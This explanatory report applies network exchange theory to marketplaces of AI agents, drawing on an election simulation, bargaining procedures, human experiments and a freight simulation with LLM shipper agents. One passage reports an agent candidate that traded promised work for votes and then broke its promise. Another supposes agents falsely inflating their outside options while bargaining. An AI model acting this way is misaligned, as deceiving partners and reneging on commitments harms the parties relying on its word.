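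No published experiment appears to have repeated the test of proposal order with the strongest models of late 2026. A marketplace operator could avoid the problem without waiting for better models, by holding all proposals for a minute and delivering them together. Suppliers would then have to compete on price and quality again, because their response times would no longer matter. An agent's instructions may also affect which partners it favours. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand market, instructs its agents to take any available profitable action at once, but also to compare competing offers before accepting. An agent that follows the first instruction more closely than the second will favour fast partners even if its model has no such bias.

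### An election with and without power

In *AI Agent Economics* (August 2026), Zhang and Shang tested what happens when one agent controls the others' access to work. They created small worlds that each had six identical agents and lasted 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 per day and a little more each time it called its model, and dropped out when it had none left. Agents could earn energy only by solving cybersecurity puzzles. Three were available each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. The agents could also talk, vote, run for office and give one another energy.

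In six of the worlds, the agent that won the election decided who got the puzzles. In the other six, the agents campaigned and voted the same way, but the winner had no authority and the system handed out the puzzles at random. In each group, three worlds used GPT models and three used DeepSeek models.

Zhang and Shang measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 as one agent gets everything. They averaged the coefficients for puzzles received and energy held. Real authority raised this average by 0.085 overall, by 0.122 in the GPT worlds and by 0.047 in the DeepSeek worlds. Most of the increase came from energy, where the coefficient rose by 0.149, compared with 0.020 for puzzles. Puzzles were distributed almost as evenly as before, but they yielded different amounts of energy, and not every agent solved the ones it got. Agents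 with authority also gave themselves more work.

Yet authority made exclusion shorter. The longest stretch an agent went without work fell by 1.5 days on average, and work went unassigned on 2.7 fewer days. In exchange theory, strong agents get rich because others are excluded, so this inequality must have had a different source.

The evidence is limited to three worlds for each combination of model and rule. Of the 400 ways to relabel the worlds within each model family, about 10 would produce a difference at least as large. This gives a p-value of 0.025, which only just meets the threshold set in advance. The effect had the same direction in both model families, but its size could easily be quite different in a larger experiment.

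The authority to assign work also gave candidates something to trade for votes. In the six worlds where the winner had this authority, candidates promised access to puzzles ten times and kept four of those promises. In three cases, an agent voted for the candidate and then received the promised work. Candidates made no such promises in the worlds where the office carried no authority. One candidate offered another agent a puzzle of its choice in return for its support, won, and gave the work to others. It later admitted that it had broken its promise.

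### Can power over rules be drawn as a position?

Part of this power fits the theory well. The elected agent has three puzzles to hand out, and five other agents have no other source of work, so they depend on it as they would on a hub with too few slots. An agent with the same title but no puzzles has nothing to offer, so the others don't depend on it.

The votes are harder to model as an exchange network. In such a network, each link's value stays the same whatever other pairs do. But a vote is worth a lot to a candidate if it decides the election and nothing if the candidate would have won anyway, so the value of one deal depends on all the others. The officeholder also depends on the voters as a group for re-election without depending on any one of them.

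A platform that charges for access is easier to represent. Suppose a buyer and seller have a deal worth 1 and could move it to another platform at a cost of 0.1. If the operator charges them more than 0.1 in total, they will leave. Like a supplier's power, the operator's power comes from their lack of a good alternative, so it falls as moving gets cheaper.

An operator can also change what agents earn without being a party to any deal. If it let the middle actor in the three-actor line make two deals instead of one, each end actor would gain 1/2 and the middle actor would lose nothing. If it gave each seller a second slot in the market with two sellers and three buyers, each seller would lose 1 and each buyer would gain 1. Calculating the balanced outcome under both rules shows which rule each agent should favour and how much the change is worth to it.

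Network exchange theory can't predict which rule the operator will choose. Predicting this requires a theory of collective decisions, because a new rule benefits every buyer, including those who did nothing to get it. If the five agents voted on the second slot, the buyers would win by three votes to two. If the operator sold the decision instead, the buyers could pay up to 3 per round and the sellers only 2, but the sellers would win if each buyer left it to the others to pay.

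## Does the prediction survive when the network is hidden?

The operator of a marketplace can look up its rules, but perhaps nobody knows all the pairs of agents that could trade with each other. This gap matters much more to anyone forecasting which agents will gain than to the agents themselves, because the offers they receive already reflect what is happening elsewhere in the network.

### Bargaining without a map

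In the four-actor line A–B–C–D, each middle actor gets 2/3 in the balanced outcome. B can reach that share without knowing that D exists. It only needs to know what C currently gets, because B would have to match that to lure C away.

Azar and colleagues studied a procedure that uses only this kind of information. After the actors have chosen their partners, one pair works out its outside options from everyone's current shares and resets its own shares by Nash's rule. Then another pair does the same. If all four actors start with 1/2 and A and B go first, B's share rises to 3/4. C's share then becomes 5/8, B's becomes 11/16 and C's becomes 21/32. Each step halves the distance to 2/3. D affects B's share even though the two never exchange a message.

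Azar and colleagues proved that this procedure approaches a balanced outcome whenever one exists for the chosen pairs, regardless of the starting shares or the order of turns, as long as every pair keeps getting a turn. But their upper limit on the time it takes grows exponentially with the size of the network. *A Natural Dynamics for Bargaining on Exchange Networks* adds the more basic objection that actors who settle on a partner before discussing terms have given up their bargaining power.

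That paper and a later one by Bayati and colleagues propose a procedure in which the pairs form during the bargaining. In each round, every actor i tells each neighbour j the most it could currently get from anyone else, written a(i,j). It then offers j that neighbour's own alternative plus half the surplus:

offer from i to j = a(j,i) + s/2, where s = w(ij) − a(i,j) − a(j,i)

If s is negative, i offers whatever the link is worth beyond i's own alternative, or nothing if there is no such excess. Everyone then updates:

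new a(i,j) = (1 − κ) × old a(i,j) + κ × best offer to i from anyone except j

The number κ, between 0 and 1, sets how far an actor moves towards the latest information.

Bayati and colleagues work through a four-actor line whose links are worth 8, 6 and 2, with κ set to 1. At first nobody claims an alternative, so everyone offers half of each link's value, and C's best offer is 3, from B. But A is offering B 4, so in the next round B offers C only 1.5. D, who has no other partner, offers C the whole 2, and from then on C's best offer comes from D. After six rounds the offers stop changing at the network's only balanced outcome, which gives 1.5 to A, 6.5 to B, and 1 each to C and D.

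If κ is strictly between 0 and 1, the procedure settles down on any network. If the network has a stable outcome, the points where it can settle are exactly the balanced outcomes. Bayati and colleagues also show how quickly the actors' claims become accurate. When no link is worth more than 1, the gap after t rounds between any actor's stated alternative and the best offer it really has is at most

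1/√(πκ(1 − κ)t)

This is about 0.11 after 100 rounds with κ at 1/2, however large the network is. Small gaps can still add up along a chain of actors, so finding the right partners may take much longer, especially when two sets of deals create almost the same total value.

Draief and Vojnović, in a paper also called *Bargaining Dynamics in Exchange Networks* (2010), calculated how fast Azar and colleagues' procedure converges on simple networks when all pairs adjust at once. In a line of ten trading pairs, the error shrinks by about 63 percent every 24 rounds. With 100 pairs, the same reduction takes about 2,000 rounds. Agents that can send only a few messages may therefore finish bargaining long before distant parts of the network have much effect on them.

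The same paper helps with a case where balance doesn't determine the price. When two sellers can each trade with either of two buyers, any common price is balanced. Suppose one seller is getting 0.8 and the other 0.3. If each moves halfway towards the other's terms, both get 0.55, and in general the shares settle at the average of the starting ones. Opening offers then determine the price, because the links don't fix it. But if both sellers adjust fully at the same moment, they swap shares and keep swapping forever.

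AI agents might not follow these procedures, in which each agent believes whatever alternative its partner states. In an isolated pair dividing 1, a supplier that falsely claims it could get 0.4 elsewhere receives 0.7 instead of 0.5. The convergence results also depend on equal division of the surplus. Bayati and colleagues show that if one side regularly gets more than half, the right pairs may take exponentially many rounds to form. This can happen even when sellers have only slightly more bargaining power than buyers, as they might if they used a better model.

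Bayati and colleagues also assume that nobody leaves until bargaining ends. In a marketplace, agents may leave as soon as they reach a deal, so those remaining face a smaller network. Neuhofer and colleagues describe a theory by Buskens and Van de Rijt that allows for this. Its actors foresee that they may lose options as others pair off, which makes their splits more equal. The theory predicted laboratory results better than equi-dependence but less well than GPI-R.

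### People with a partial view

Chakraborty and colleagues tested bargaining with local information on networks of 36 people. Participants could see how many partners each neighbour had, how many deals that neighbour was allowed to make, and the best offer currently open to them. This is close to the information that Bayati and colleagues' procedure requires. Each link was worth $2 and each game lasted a minute. The researchers ran 54 games, covering 18 combinations of network and deal limits.

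One network was designed to test whether people respond to competition they can't see. It had a red group and a blue group of three people each. Everyone in both groups had six trading partners, and each of those partners had seven of their own, so both groups saw the same thing on their screens. But the red group's partners could also trade with people who had no other partner, and the blue group's could not. In theory, the red group should do worse, because those people, its unseen rivals, would accept almost any deal.

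Chakraborty and colleagues report that competition people couldn't see affected their bargains, even where their immediate surroundings were indistinguishable. Across the experiments, people did better when their partners' other partners had more links. But over a third of deals were equal splits, and very one-sided deals were rare, although the balanced outcome often predicts them.

In the Barcelona experiment by Charness and colleagues, everyone knew the whole network and could see every proposal, yet earnings in the larger market moved less than the theory predicted. The two experiments also differed in network size, bargaining rules and time limits, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of information. *Experimenting with Networks* (2025) describes a better design that compares groups that know different amounts about the network. It also cites evidence that people's beliefs about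 their real social networks are often wrong, so experiments with partial information may be more realistic.

### A forecast with one link missing

Suppose a forecaster sees the line A–B–C and predicts that B will take everything. If A also has a partner D that the forecaster doesn't know about, the network is the four-actor line D–A–B–C. B gets only 2/3, A rises from nothing to the same share, and C gets 1/3, so one missing link makes the forecast wrong for all three. If C also has an unseen partner, B gets nothing. B can learn that its position is weaker when A refuses its offers, but a forecaster who has only the diagram has no way to find out.

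Many missing links don't affect the prediction. A predicted outcome remains stable if the two actors on the missing link already get a combined total of at least what the link is worth. B is already getting 1, so an unseen link between B and a newcomer would change nothing, but an unseen link between A and C would overturn the prediction because both are getting 0.

This check tests only whether an outcome is stable. If A and B form one isolated pair and C and D form another, each agent gets 1/2. That outcome is still stable if B and C have a hidden link, but in the balanced outcome B and C would get 2/3 each.

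A forecast of strong power is more reliable when there are many weak actors. Suppose a hub seller can make one deal per round, and each buyer that appears to have no other seller has a 30 percent chance of having one that is hidden. The hub can take everything only if at least two buyers actually have no other seller. With two buyers, the chance of that is only 49 percent. With ten, the chance that the forecast fails is about 1 in 7,000. This calculation assumes that the hidden links are independent, but a private channel used by all ten buyers could connect them to other sellers at once.

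In an agent marketplace, D could be a supplier that A's firm has used for years but that doesn't appear in any search, or an agent that A met on the platform and now trades with elsewhere. Shared ownership can also make a forecast wrong, even without a hidden trading link. If one firm owns both A and C and stops them competing, they bargain as a single actor and B gets 1/2 instead of everything.

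A forecaster can also include links that don't exist. If D appears in the listings but has stopped taking work, the network D–A–B–C is really A–B–C, and a forecast of 2/3 for B is too low.

### Links that the platform draws

If agents can choose only from search results, the operator determines which links they can use. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, July 2026) shows how such decisions can affect a simulated freight market. Fifty AI agents, each acting for a shipper, chose among 20 carriers for 30 days. Each shipper had one load per day, and its agent saw a list of carriers with their prices, ratings, daily capacities and scores for specialist skills. The agent ranked three carriers, and the first with enough room took the load. Most runs used GPT-5.4 mini, but Ezaki and colleagues repeated the test of list length with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

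The carriers were simple programs that did not bargain. Each carrier raised its price when requests exceeded its capacity and lowered it when requests fell short. The experiment therefore provides evidence about who gets the business, but it doesn't test how two agents divide a gain.

When shippers could see all 20 carriers, the most popular one received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices on the first day across runs. The top three together received 79 percent on average. This concentration then fell because the favourite could not carry everyone's load, and the shippers it turned away tried others, including cheap carriers with no ratings yet. In one run, the favourite's price reached the maximum within 13 days and its share of first choices fell from 74 to about 12 percent.

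Ezaki and colleagues measured lasting concentration by the top three carriers' share of first choices, giving recent days more weight. With GPT agents, this share averaged 0.26 over the last five days when lists were short and 0.43 when all 20 carriers were shown. Most of the rise came as the list grew from 10 to 15 carriers. Random choice would give 0.18. Gemini agents reached 0.51 with the full list, while Claude agents stayed between 0.25 and 0.31 at every list length.

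As lists grew from three carriers to all 20, the favourite's share of the GPT agents' first choices rose from about 9 to 14 percent because more agents saw it, not because they preferred it more strongly. With three carriers on a list, only 15 percent of lists included the favourite, and agents who saw it chose it 57 percent of the time. With all 20 listed, every agent saw it and 14 percent chose it.

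In the freight market, longer lists increased the number of requests a few carriers received, even though more links might be expected to make a market more equal. Neuhofer and colleagues report that power differences in exchange networks shrink as the number of links grows relative to the network's size. But power in those networks means the share an actor keeps per deal, rather than the number of requests it receives.

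### What disclosing capacity changed

Ezaki and colleagues then showed shippers how much room each carrier had left that day. Final concentration fell to 0.29, from 0.46 in the ten comparison runs. The shippers' average gain per unit of freight rose from 0.19 to 0.41. The total gain also rose, from 0.63 to 0.76, as fewer loads went unserved, so the shippers' extra gain did not come only from the carriers.

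Disclosure did not change which carriers a shipper could choose or how much they could carry, so a theorist who knew the links and capacities would have made the same prediction either way. That prediction would have been too favourable to the shippers. The carriers had room for 30 percent more freight than the shippers were expected to send. If all carriers were alike and every shipper could reach them all, this spare capacity should have pushed prices down towards cost. But without disclosure, the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96, in a market where carrying a load was worth 1.2 to the shipper.

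Part of that rise comes from the pricing rule. A load that three carriers turned away counted as excess demand at all three, even though only one of them could have carried it. If the carriers had bargained, those with empty trucks might have cut their prices instead.

Knowing the links would not have been enough to forecast the final concentration either. It ranged from about 0.31 to 0.69 across runs, and 76 percent of the variation came from differences in the carriers and loads the simulation drew. Replacing customer ratings with the carriers' true reliability had no detectable effect, but reliability never affected whether a load arrived, so the agents lost nothing by ignoring it.

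### When everyone has the same favourite

GPI-R starts from each actor's chance of a deal, calculated as if actors chose partners independently and at random. Suppose two clients can each choose either of two identical suppliers. If they choose independently and at random, each supplier has a 75 percent chance that at least one client picks it first. If both clients run the same model and prefer the same supplier, that chance is 100 percent for the preferred supplier and zero for the other, even though the two suppliers have the same links. The client that loses out can try the other supplier only if it has enough time and messages left for another attempt.

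A stable outcome is possible even when all clients prefer the same supplier. If every client values one supplier's work at 1.1 and the other's at 1, the better supplier can charge 0.1 more and both will find customers. The freight agents crowded onto one carrier because they chose without taking the others' choices into account. Showing the remaining capacity gave them information about those choices before they made their own.

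Using models from several companies did not clearly reduce concentration. On the first day, GPT, Claude and Gemini agents all favoured the same carrier out of 20. When Ezaki and colleagues divided the shippers among the three models, average concentration was 0.41 instead of 0.46, a difference that could be due to chance. They also cite an experiment by Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in which people learned to make different choices from one another, but language models in the same games kept making similar choices even when they would have earned more by differing.

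Agents that react in the same way can also cause swings, as when the two sellers kept swapping shares because both adjusted fully at the same moment. Copies of one model that see the same crowded supplier may all leave it together and crowd the next one. Bayati and colleagues prevent such swings by having actors adjust only partway in each round. A marketplace could try to prevent them by staggering when agents choose.

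The freight simulation probably overstates how alike real agents would be. All 50 shippers had the same instructions, except that each was given one of five priorities, such as low cost or reliability. Ezaki and colleagues treat the first-day result as an upper bound, because real firms would write their own instructions and have different contracts and tools.

### Rebuilding the network from records

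A list of completed payments is not enough to reconstruct an exchange network. In the stable outcome of the four-actor line, A trades with B and C trades with D, so a payment record would look like two isolated pairs. An observer would predict equal splits because the record omits the unused link between B and C, which raises their shares to 2/3.

To find that link, the observer needs to know which candidates each agent saw, including the ones it didn't choose. Records of offers show which of those candidates the agent bargained with and on what terms. Refusals help the observer estimate outside options. If a supplier turns down 0.3 and accepts 0.4 from another client moments later, its alternative to the first deal was worth at least 0.4. The observer also needs times and remaining capacities, because a supplier that was full at that moment could not have taken a new deal without displacing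 another.

Ezaki and colleagues kept such a record, logging every prompt, reply and change in the market for about 190,000 choices, so anyone can check which carriers a shipper saw before it chose. The operator of a live marketplace could keep similar logs, but they would not show private channels or common owners. A supplier that keeps refusing offers above its predicted share may have an unseen partner, or it may just be stubborn, as many of the AI traders in the double auction were.

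Even if the record is complete, the network may be too large for most exchange theories. Neuhofer and colleagues put the practical limit for these theories at about 12 actors, and the freight market had 70. Short candidate lists would make it easier to divide such a network into pieces, but the freight platform drew a new list for every load, so the pieces would change from day to day.

The balanced outcome doesn't have this size limit. Kleinberg and Tardos found an efficient way to calculate it, and an observer could also simulate Bayati and colleagues' procedure, in which the work per round grows only in proportion to the number of links. But the balanced outcome's predictions for people in weak-power networks were too extreme.

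Strong-power positions are easier to identify, because the observer needs to know only which agents can be left without a deal when the total number of deals is as large as possible. Computers can work this out quickly for very large networks. The observer can then add suspected links, remove doubtful ones and repeat the calculation to see which forecasts change.
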